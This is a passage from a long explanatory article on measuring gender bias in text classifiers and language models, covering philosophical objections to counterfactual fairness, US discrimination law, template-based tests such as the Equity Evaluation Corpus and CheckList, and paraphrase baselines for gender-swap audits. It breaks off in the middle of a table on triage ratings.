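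The results depend on strong assumptions. The link between the attribute and the label must come entirely from bias in the data, so the theory does not cover a job in which gender affects performance. The theory also assumes that no effects cancel exactly. That is reasonable when cancellation would be a coincidence, but a developer can cause it deliberately by adjusting a classifier until the selection rates match. The certificate rule's equal rates were produced this way, so they are not evidence of counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the broader claim, made in an earlier paper's title, that counterfactual fairness "is basically demographic parity" (equal selection rates).

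### The objection that gender is not a detachable attribute

Anthis and Veitch also admit that it is unclear which counterfactual to consider. They imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated as high-risk, and ask whether, if Bob were White, his parents would be White too and would have raised him in the same neighbourhood. The same problem arises for a woman who applies for a job, because if she had been a man, she might have taken a different degree or never applied.

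Some critics think this is more than a gap in our knowledge. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the counterfactual view, on which we must ask what would have happened if a person's race "and only their race" had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the "only" for both race and sex. To use a causal diagram, we must treat sex as separate from its supposed effects, such as the choice of a university department, and assume that we can change each link without disturbing the rest. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. On their view, maths is "a male-y thing", and if it were not, being a man or a woman would mean something different.

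They compare this with religion. One Catholic may skip Sunday Mass and still be a Catholic. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and attended Saturday services at a temple instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. So it makes little sense to ask what being Catholic causes apart from all Catholic beliefs and practices.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also consider an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but they argue that it would not be the wrong we call discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns around sex, and the analyst removes those patterns to isolate a direct effect.

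Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts. A skirt means something different on a man, so whether a lower rate of job offers for him is discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear. Similarly, "He took three years off to raise his children" and "She took three years off to raise her children" differ only in their pronouns, but many readers would draw different conclusions about the two careers. A tester who requires a classifier to score both sentences equally has made a moral judgment, probably a good one, that does not come from the experiment.

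Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies "important and valuable" and argues that they provide evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that the applicants in them deserve equal treatment. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the argument to studies that claim to change only a decision-maker's perception of race. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person who pushed was Black. If perceiving race changes how people perceive everything else, the researcher cannot hold everything else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers can still test for discrimination but should state what they take race to be and what they think fair treatment requires.

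### The reply that the test concerns a signal

Weinberger (2021) replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* that an audit study changes a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, and never anyone's race itself. Nobody needs a complete theory of race to observe whether employers respond to that signal.

Weinberger illustrates this with Kohler-Hausmann's own example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann points out that someone who studied only capes would never understand the hierarchy. But lending a Non-Royal a cape and watching whether people step aside is still a good way to find out whether they treat Royals differently. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged artwork into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see how the price changes.

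Garg and colleagues defend their method in similar terms, saying that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. This defense works especially well for classifiers because a classifier receives only the text, and the tester can change the pronoun precisely. A human interviewer also picks up signals that no researcher controls.

Weinberger also notes in the reply that changing a signal of a category, such as a pronoun that signals gender, reveals the category's whole effect on an outcome only if the category affects the outcome through that signal alone. In a letter, gender can also affect the classifier's output through the rest of the text, so passing the test shows only that the classifier does not use the pronoun.

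The objection still partly applies here, because somebody has to decide what counts as the signal. Pronouns clearly belong in p, but "mother of two", "maternity leave" and "captain of the women's rugby team" could go in either p or r, and no formula determines which. A tester who puts them in r holds them fixed, so the classifier can penalise them and still pass.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

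US employment law treats the two questions separately. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that does not mention sex but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The pronoun-swap test resembles the usual test for disparate treatment, and the selection-rate gap is the kind of evidence used to start a disparate-impact case.

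Pronoun-swap tests closely resemble the legal test for disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to act against people "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this as a requirement to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

It is not always obvious which one thing to change. Bostock was a gay man, and as Krishnamurthi and Salib describe in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation*, the majority changed his sex but kept his attraction to men, so it compared him with a woman attracted to men. If the employer would have kept her on, sex made the difference. Justice Alito, dissenting, treated sexual orientation as a separate characteristic that Title VII does not cover.

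Testers must choose which gendered words to swap. Suppose a biography reads "He and his husband run a bakery." Changing only the words for the subject gives "She and her husband run a bakery", while changing every gendered word gives "She and her wife run a bakery". A classifier that marks down people in same-sex marriages would score the narrow edit differently from the original. It could still pass the full swap, because both versions describe a same-sex couple. The narrow edit follows the majority's reasoning in *Bostock*, so a tester who used only the full swap could miss a form of discrimination that the Court has ruled illegal.

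A pass does not rule out disparate treatment in other cases either. An employer who adopted the "led" rule to exclude women would be discriminating intentionally, and no pronoun swap would reveal it.

Disparate impact does not require intent. Under the traditional Title VII procedure, as summarised in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the person suing shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For the "led" rule, the disparity is the 20-point gap, and the dispute would be about whether the word is relevant to the job.

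A disparity is weaker evidence in claims under the US Constitution. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a challenge to the death penalty in Georgia, in which the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough evidence without proof that race had played a part.

The federal government has been retreating from disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order giving their enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. In its view, the law prohibits only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw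 Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Appel 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). A disparate-impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

These decisions change what federal agencies enforce, but they do not repeal Title VII. They make a pronoun-swap test more attractive to an employer who cares only about federal enforcement, because the test checks for the kind of discrimination the agencies still pursue.

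Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that one of the Federal Trade Commission's arguments was that disparate impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The certificate rule raises the same worry for gender, because it closes the gap by treating "she" and "he" differently. The employer could instead remove the disparity without using pronouns, by dropping the rule based on "led" if that word does little to predict who can do the job.

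### Texts for which the output should change

A classifier should not have to give the same output after a pronoun swap when gender affects the correct answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 9% of women and 1% of men whose notes describe a certain rash and joint pain have a particular autoimmune disease. An invariant classifier must give both groups the same probability. With equal numbers of women and men, the most accurate single figure is 5%, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. If doctors refer patients above 6%, none of these women is referred, although all of them should be. In this case, a change in output after a pronoun swap would be a sign that a classifier is working.

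Statistical relevance alone does not justify a difference, however. Where most surgeons are men, "he" also makes it more likely that an ambiguous biography of a hospital worker describes a surgeon. A classifier that uses this clue may make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the women who are surgeons. This case differs from the disease case in two ways. Sex can help cause a disease, but changing the pronoun in a surgeon's biography does not change the person's occupation. Using the information also benefits the patient but disadvantages the woman surgeon.

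Insults are a different kind of exception. "She belongs in the kitchen" is a familiar sexist insult, but "He belongs in the kitchen" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". A moderation system that must score both versions alike will either miss the insult or flag a harmless sentence. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores in these cases can harm the more vulnerable group.

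Their experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that was penalized during training for giving different scores to texts that differed only in an identity term. Among test comments containing identity terms, only the ordinary classifier was right on 83, and one of the researchers labelled 27 of these as asymmetric. Only the penalized classifier was right on 20, none of which was asymmetric. The labels are one person's judgment, but the pattern is what one would expect if the penalized classifier had learned to ignore words that sometimes matter.

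Garg and colleagues tried to require invariance only where it is appropriate by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer. But the classifier also became insensitive to identity terms in toxic comments, where the average difference in score when one term replaced another fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had learned to represent the identity terms as nearly interchangeable.

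## Tests built from template sentences

A tester can write new sentences to avoid texts where the swap should change the output. A template is a fixed sentence with one or more slots, such as "[Person] feels [emotion]." The tester fills the first slot with "she" and then "he", or "my daughter" and then "my son", and leaves the rest unchanged. A sentiment classifier should then score both versions the same. The sentences contain no other names or people to complicate the swap, and a few templates with short word lists produce thousands of them.

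### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built their Equity Evaluation Corpus from eleven templates. Seven include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw [person] in the market." The person slot has 60 possible values. Twenty are gendered words or phrases in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other 40 are first names, half of them women's, chosen to suggest that the person is African American or European American. Each emotional template also has a slot for one of 20 emotion words. That makes 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 emotional sentences and 4 × 60 = 240 neutral ones, or 8,640 in total.

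The systems came from a 2018 competition to rate the feelings expressed in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems, each of which scored anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer felt) from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams the corpus as a second test set and revealed its purpose only afterwards, so nobody could tune a system to pass.

For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and used a paired t-test to check whether the signed gap differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They ran 438 such tests, one for gender and one for race on each system, so the usual 5% threshold would produce about 22 false alarms even if no system were biased. To correct for this, they divided the threshold by 438.

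| Score predicted | Systems | Women's sentences higher | Men's sentences higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 219 | 98 | 69 | 52 |

Of the 219 systems, 167 (76%) consistently scored one gender higher, and 186 (85%) consistently scored one race higher. Most systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names. The gender differences were usually small, averaging 0.03 or less in the systems with a significant bias, but the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a consistent difference of 0.03 would matter in practice, since that depends on how the score is used.

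The 52 systems that "passed", meaning they showed no significant difference, reacted more strongly to gender than the systems that scored women's sentences significantly higher, but they did so in both directions, so the effects cancelled. Among the 12 systems that passed for anger, the women's sentence scored 0.042 higher on average in the pairs where it scored higher, and the men's sentence scored 0.043 higher in the others. In the 21 systems that gave women's sentences significantly higher anger scores, the corresponding figures were only 0.019 and 0.014. The results for fear, joy and sadness show the same pattern. Most of the systems that passed also did poorly on real tweets.

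The number of pairs also affected the results. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the four neutral templates, which give 44 comparisons per system, 190 of the 219 systems showed no significant difference, although the average differences were no smaller. The same systems looked much fairer mainly because the test had too few comparisons to detect the bias.

A simple baseline system that learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets also treated the genders differently, so at least some of the bias came from the tweets.

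### CheckList

The CheckList toolkit, which Ribeiro and colleagues published two years later, uses templates to test many abilities besides fairness. In addition to invariance tests, it has minimum functionality tests and directional expectation tests. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a classifier should not call negative. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

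Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. For the invariance tests they edited real tweets about airlines. They counted a failure when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
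| A different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| A different neutral word | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The published examples of name changes replace Sharon with Erin and Jon with Sean, which keeps the person's apparent gender the same, so failures on this test are not evidence of gender bias. Every system also failed more often when a neutral word changed, such as "the" to "our", than when a name changed. If a tester had replaced Sharon with Sean and Google's classifier had failed on 15% of the tweets, those failures might have had nothing to do with gender.

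CheckList's fairness test for sentiment uses the template "I am a [protected group] [noun]", as in "I am a black woman." The three commercial classifiers correctly rated all these sentences neutral. One of the research models always rated them negative when they contained "black", "gay" or "lesbian" and positive when they contained "straight" or "Asian". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the commercial classifiers' success shows only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

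Gender bias did appear in a reading test of another BERT model. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" instead of "doctor", it wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The model was bad at sentences of this form in general, and it apparently relied on the stereotype when it could not follow the grammar.

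### The same kind of test on newer models

In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) tested four small language models released in 2023 and 2024 on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They asked each model to rate the emotional intensity of each sentence from 1 to 100. The table shows the average rating for sentences about women minus the average for sentences about men.

| Emotion | TinyLlama | Phi-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
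|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −3.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Fear | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| Joy | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Sadness | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.8 |

These gaps are about as large as those found in 2018. A gap of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale used then equals 3 points here. Kumar and colleagues write that all the models score women slightly higher, but their figures for TinyLlama contradict this. Some of the differences are probably noise, because the models' answers were partly random, and the comparison includes no significance test. About two thirds of TinyLlama's anger gap comes from the word "displeasing".

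*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test with short captions about a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender. It found no significant gender bias in the emotions that GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama assigned, but found bias for at least one emotion in GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama. GPT-5 mini did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, which suggests progress. But TinyLlama also passed, although it was by far the weakest model in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, so a model can pass without being a good classifier.

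A model can also get a good bias score by giving nearly every input the same rating. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) measured geographic bias by asking models to rate places on topics such as intelligence, morality and attractiveness. GPT-6 Luna had almost no measured bias because it rated nearly everything close to 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. It still distinguished between places on factual questions about temperature and infant mortality. A language model that gave every job applicant a 5 would pass a pronoun-swap test in the same way, but its ratings wouldn't help an employer choose between applicants.

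The researchers also checked whether GPT-6 Luna had learned to look unbiased only on the original wording, and found no sign that it had. But when they reversed the rating scale, it refused to rate intelligence from a place's coordinates 61% of the time, up from 10%. In a gender test, a tester who discards refusals would miss a model that refuses more often for one gender.

### Rewording the template

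The result of a bias test should not depend on how the tester phrased the sentence. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies and filled them with the same words as before. For instance, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation." A small group of experts voted on which rewordings to keep.

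For sentiment, researchers wrote 40 rewordings of seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and tested a classifier based on RoBERTa. Thirteen of the rewordings changed the conclusion about gender. Nine changed it from significantly higher scores for men to no significant difference, three from no significant difference to higher scores for men, and one from higher scores for men to higher scores for women.

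Only one of the 13 changes reversed the direction of the gap. The other 12 crossed the line between significant and not significant, which a small change in the gap can cause. Still, the nine are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a pass, because a tester who happened to write one of those sentences would have cleared a classifier that failed on the original.

The changes in three other tasks were larger.

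| Task | Bias measure | Original | Average after rewording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Gender difference in the probability of the correct answer, "neutral" | −0.037 | 0.007 | −81% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Total deviation, over all identity terms, in the rate of missed toxic comments | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |
| Filling in a missing word | Share of negative traits that the model associates more with men | 21.1% | 55.3% | +162% |

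These percentages are not comparable, since each describes a different measure. The 81% fall is between two small numbers, and the toxicity measure covers many identities besides gender. The last row is the most troubling because the same model appears biased against men or against women depending on the verb. Changing "[Person] is [trait]" to "[Person] was [trait]" raised the share of negative traits associated with men to 71%, while "[Person] can be described as [trait]" lowered it to 3%.

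Seshadri and colleagues tested only RoBERTa, and some of their rewordings change the meaning a little. "[Person] feels [emotion]" describes a mood, but one replacement says that the person is dealing with a certain kind of situation. Later work on other models finds smaller effects. *BiAxisBias* (2026) used five equivalent wordings of a general test of social bias on eight language models, and each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. Across three wordings, 10.5% of the outcomes changed, but 6.3% changed when the researchers asked the same question three times, so much of the instability was unrelated to wording. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

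The direction of a bias also seems fairly robust to a change of template. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Wherever a gender score differed from zero, a second template gave a score in the same direction. In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), small differences in the wording of sentences about people in various occupations had little effect on the overall fairness score.

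A gap measured with template sentences may not be equally large in ordinary text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart the two versions of a sentence lie in a language model's internal representations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation by gender fell from 8.3 with templates to 2.8 with more natural paraphrases, although the versions remained almost perfectly distinguishable. The study did not measure the effect on the model's outputs.

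### Stating what ordinary text leaves unsaid

Rewording templates cannot remove a flaw that they all share. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues argue in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024, revised January 2026) that many templates have such a flaw because they state things that writers normally leave out. For example, American writers have tended to write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. They mark the case that departs from what readers assume, which linguists call markedness. A template that names the group every time therefore produces sentences that are ordinary for one group and odd for the other.

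Kohankhaki and colleagues tested this idea for race. They filled templates with different racial terms, producing sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", and used language models from several families to classify their sentiment. On one set of templates, most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often for the White group than for the average group. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The results were much the same whether they fine-tuned the models or prompted them.

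They doubt that the models are biased against White people and suggest that "White" was rarely used this way in the training data. The experiments did not isolate the cause, and the models may instead have learned to associate the word with discussions of racism. Under either explanation, the test would measure how a model responds to the word "White", which is a poor guide to how it handles the many texts about White people that never mention race. The problem may also be shrinking. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of this error averaged 21 percentage points in Llama-2-13B but 2 points in the newer Llama-3-8B.

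The experiments did not cover gender. The argument applies to phrases such as "female CEO" and "male nurse", but much less to "she" and "he", because English writers can hardly describe someone at length without a pronoun, so neither looks out of place. This is an advantage of pronoun swaps over tests that insert an adjective.

Inserting a description raises a further difficulty, because any added words might change the output. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, adding a random web address or user name changed 7% to 25% of predictions. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 texts and had three small language models label the sentiment, with access to passages retrieved by a search program. Between 18% and 33% of the labels changed, and gender terms accounted for 11% to 15% of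 those changes. Without a comparison with harmless additions, it is unclear how many of the changes reflect bias.

### What templates do well

The main advantage of templates is control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, point out that real text is more varied but may contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the text or the model. A template removes that doubt. Designers can make templates longer and more realistic without losing control. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) used a whole profile of a person called Alex Wilson and changed only the pronouns, to "he", "she" or "they". The name suits all three, so it never clashes with the pronoun.

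Templates also take little effort to write and are good at exposing faults. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people with some experience of language technology had two hours to test a model. Those who used CheckList's list of abilities and its template tools found about six significant bugs each, while those who worked unaided found about two. Microsoft's sentiment analysis team had already tested its classifier extensively, but found many new bugs with CheckList in a session of about five hours.

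Tests on real text can miss faults that template sentences reveal. A BERT sentiment model was right about 91.5% of real sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 74% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

A failure on a template is informative even if the sentence is artificial. If a classifier reliably scores a sentence differently when "she" replaces "he", it is using the pronoun, and the developer has something to fix. The developer learns much less from a pass, especially because short templates contain few of the proxies for gender found in a CV or reference letter.

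Template scores can also be a poor basis for choosing between models. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short, artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. Across seven language models, the two kinds of test did not agree, and the model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was no more likely than chance to be the least biased on the realistic ones. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the realistic tasks involved writing text rather than classifying it. But a buyer who picks the classifier with the smallest template gap has no good evidence that it will have the smallest gap on real applications.

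## Swaps in real text compared with harmless rewording

Swapping the gender in real texts avoids the artificial sentences of a template, but a classifier may change its output after almost any edit. Yang and colleagues gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They had first removed the questions in which gender matters to the answer. When they swapped the patient's gender, the model chose a different answer for 14.9% of the patients. When they reworded one sentence without changing the gender, the model chose a different answer for 14.1%.

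The two figures differ by only about seven patients out of 919, which chance could easily produce, so most of the changed answers probably had little to do with gender. On its own, the first figure looks like evidence of serious gender bias.

### Why a swap needs a comparison

A tester who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis can only change words, for example by replacing "male" with "female", changing every pronoun, or turning "28M" into "28F" in a forum post. Each edit changes the stated gender, but it also introduces words that appeared in different contexts in the model's training data. In causal inference, this is called a compound treatment. If the output changes, the tester can't tell whether the change in gender or the change in wording caused it.

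Testers usually assume that the choice of words makes no difference, which statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. This assumption often fails for language models, and it failed for the sentiment classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested.

Yang and colleagues propose a paraphrase baseline, which they liken to a placebo. The tester makes a third version of each text that keeps the gender and meaning but changes some wording. Gender has an effect of its own only if the swap changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

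The paraphrase must also change about as much of the text as the swap does. In one test, GPT-5.2 reworded 100 medical cases to different degrees, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, judged whether each patient could manage at home. Llama changed its answer in 6% of cases when the rewording changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it changed 60%. A tester who compared a light gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore underestimate the effect of gender.

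In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to paraphrase each text so that the share of tokens changed was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the gender swap. In one post, a 28-year-old woman says her arms hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the post's 58 tokens, and the paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

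### The test statistic

For each text, the tester measures how far the output moves after the gender swap and subtracts how far it moves after the paraphrase:

Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

Here xᵢ is the original text, xᵢ′ the gender-swapped version and xᵢ″ the paraphrase, while d is a distance between two outputs, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a classifier gives the original a probability of 0.95 for "nurse", the swapped version 0.85 and the paraphrase 0.90. The two divergences are 0.021 and 0.007, so Δᵢ is 0.014. The tester averages these differences over all n texts and divides by the standard error, where s is the standard deviation of the differences:

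t = Δ̄ / (s / √n)

The null hypothesis is that the true average is zero or less, meaning that the swap changes the output no more than rewording does. Only a large positive t is evidence against it.

For the flip rate, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw n texts at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and subtract the flip rate for paraphrases from the flip rate for swaps. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. If the difference is zero or negative in fewer than 5% of the draws, it is significant at the 5% level. Neither test measures direction, so the results would be the same whether the swaps favoured women, men or neither.

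### Gender effects no larger than rewording

On the MedQA questions, the small model's excess of 0.8 percentage points was far from significant (p = 0.27). A larger version of DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, changed its answers about half as often. In the larger model, swapping gender changed slightly more answers than rewording did (7.4% versus 6.0%, a difference of about 13 patients, p = 0.038). This evidence is weak because the comparison was one of four tests, and neither of the larger model's two results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

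A re-analysis of MedPerturb challenges an earlier finding more directly. A team led by Abinitha Gourabathina released this set of altered medical cases in 2025 and concluded that changes to gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced doctors. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, adding paraphrases. The models read 100 cases and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. The four kinds of edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", and added emphasis such as "really".

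The four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for emphatic language in the smaller model, and none of the gender edits had a significant effect. A gender swap caused at most one more flip per 100 cases than rewording did. The gender edits also had no significant effect when compared with the original case plus the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

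The third re-analysis used DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. Each of the 70 scenarios describes a person and asks for a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues took a white man aged 60 as the reference and changed his gender, race or age, which gave 14 contrasts. They measured the effects in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A 50% probability of "yes" has log-odds of 0, and raising the log-odds by 1 takes the probability to 73%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, making the person a woman raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.33 on average, making the person non-binary by 0.70, and making the person Black by 1.00. But none of the 14 contrasts, in either model, changed the output significantly more than rewording did.

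A test that could not detect any effect would also produce these results, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they swapped the gender in the medical cases and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. In the other, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which should not change the answer. Only one of the five measures detected a difference in the smaller model, and it barely did so. These controls show that the test can detect a very large effect and seldom raises false alarms, but not that it can detect a modest effect.

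### Why repeating the same prompt is not enough

A simpler baseline is to give the model the same text several times and see how often its answer changes. Yang and colleagues did this with the MedPerturb cases, drawing ten answers for each version of each case. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repetition did. Those 14 included the gender swap on two of the three questions for the larger model.

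Twelve of those 14 effects, including both gender effects, were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. A tester who had only repeated the prompts would have reported gender effects that may have been reactions to wording. However, the two comparisons use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is stricter by design. Yang and colleagues do not work out how much of the difference in results comes from the baseline itself.

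### A bias that rarely changes the label

It is also a mistake to conclude from few flips that gender has no effect. Yang and colleagues took biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. In the larger model, Qwen3-32B, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. With 4,472 biographies, the difference was statistically significant, but a buyer might reasonably have ignored it.

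The log-odds of "professor" showed a clearer pattern. Let yᵢ be the log-odds for biography i, and let dᵢ be +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it did the reverse. The directional test fits this equation:

yᵢ(swapped) − yᵢ(paraphrased) = β dᵢ + εᵢ

The error term εᵢ captures any other differences between the two versions, and β is in effect the signed difference in log-odds relative to the paraphrase. For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, meaning that changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the reverse swap raised them by the same amount.

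A shift of half a unit multiplies the odds by about 0.61. Its effect on the probability depends on where the biography starts:

| Probability of "professor", male version | Log-odds, male version | Log-odds, female version | Probability of "professor", female version | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.41 | 0.998 | No |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.92 | No |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.71 | No |
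| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.48 | Yes |

The label changes only if the male version's log-odds lie between 0 and 0.5. Few biographies are in that range, because the model's predicted probabilities were usually very close to 0 or 1 and the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centred on zero, only about 1% of biographies would change label.

The flip rate can miss the bias in a smaller sample. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had an excess flip rate of 0.3 points, which was not significant. It would have passed a test based on flips, although its β was −0.55, slightly larger in magnitude than for Qwen3-32B.

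The directional test is much more sensitive because random changes cancel out. Suppose rewording typically moves a biography's log-odds by 3 units, up as often as down. Over 4,472 biographies, those movements would average only about 0.04. A steady shift of 0.5 is much smaller than the typical movement but more than ten times that average, so it is easy to detect.

But rewording sometimes shifts the average result. Yang and colleagues also re-examined Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, using the 2019 model GPT-2 Large. Rewording alone significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. This is a good reason to measure a directional effect against the paraphrase, as they do, rather than the original text.

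On the same bell-curve assumption, a shift of half a unit would move a person in the middle of a list of 1,000 candidates by about 10 to 13 places. That is a small effect, though it could change who makes a shortlist. The same shift would do more damage in a classifier whose scores were closer together or whose threshold fell where many candidates scored.

The professor and nurse result also makes the DiscrimEval result less reassuring, because the 14 DiscrimEval contrasts were tested only for size. An average shift of +0.33 or +1.00 over 70 scenarios could be a consistent preference that is no larger than the shifts caused by rewording. The directional test revealed such a preference in the biographies, but Yang and colleagues did not run it on DiscrimEval because that design compares several groups with one reference person instead of swapping in two directions.

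### Triage ratings of women and men

Two clinical audits from 2026 swapped gender on a larger scale but had no paraphrase baseline. Young and Matthews used 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions, built from a Boston hospital's emergency records with invented first names. The swap changed the patient's stated gender and first name. Five language models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and all five models had higher rates.

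A better comparison than the 5% limit is their edit that deleted the whole identifying line, including age, and made any remaining pronouns neutral. This should have made the two versions in each pair identical, so any remaining flips must come from instability in the model or the service running it. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more flips went against women than against men.

| Model | Flip rate after name and gender swap | Flip rate with identifying line deleted | Ratio after swap |
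|---|---|---|---|
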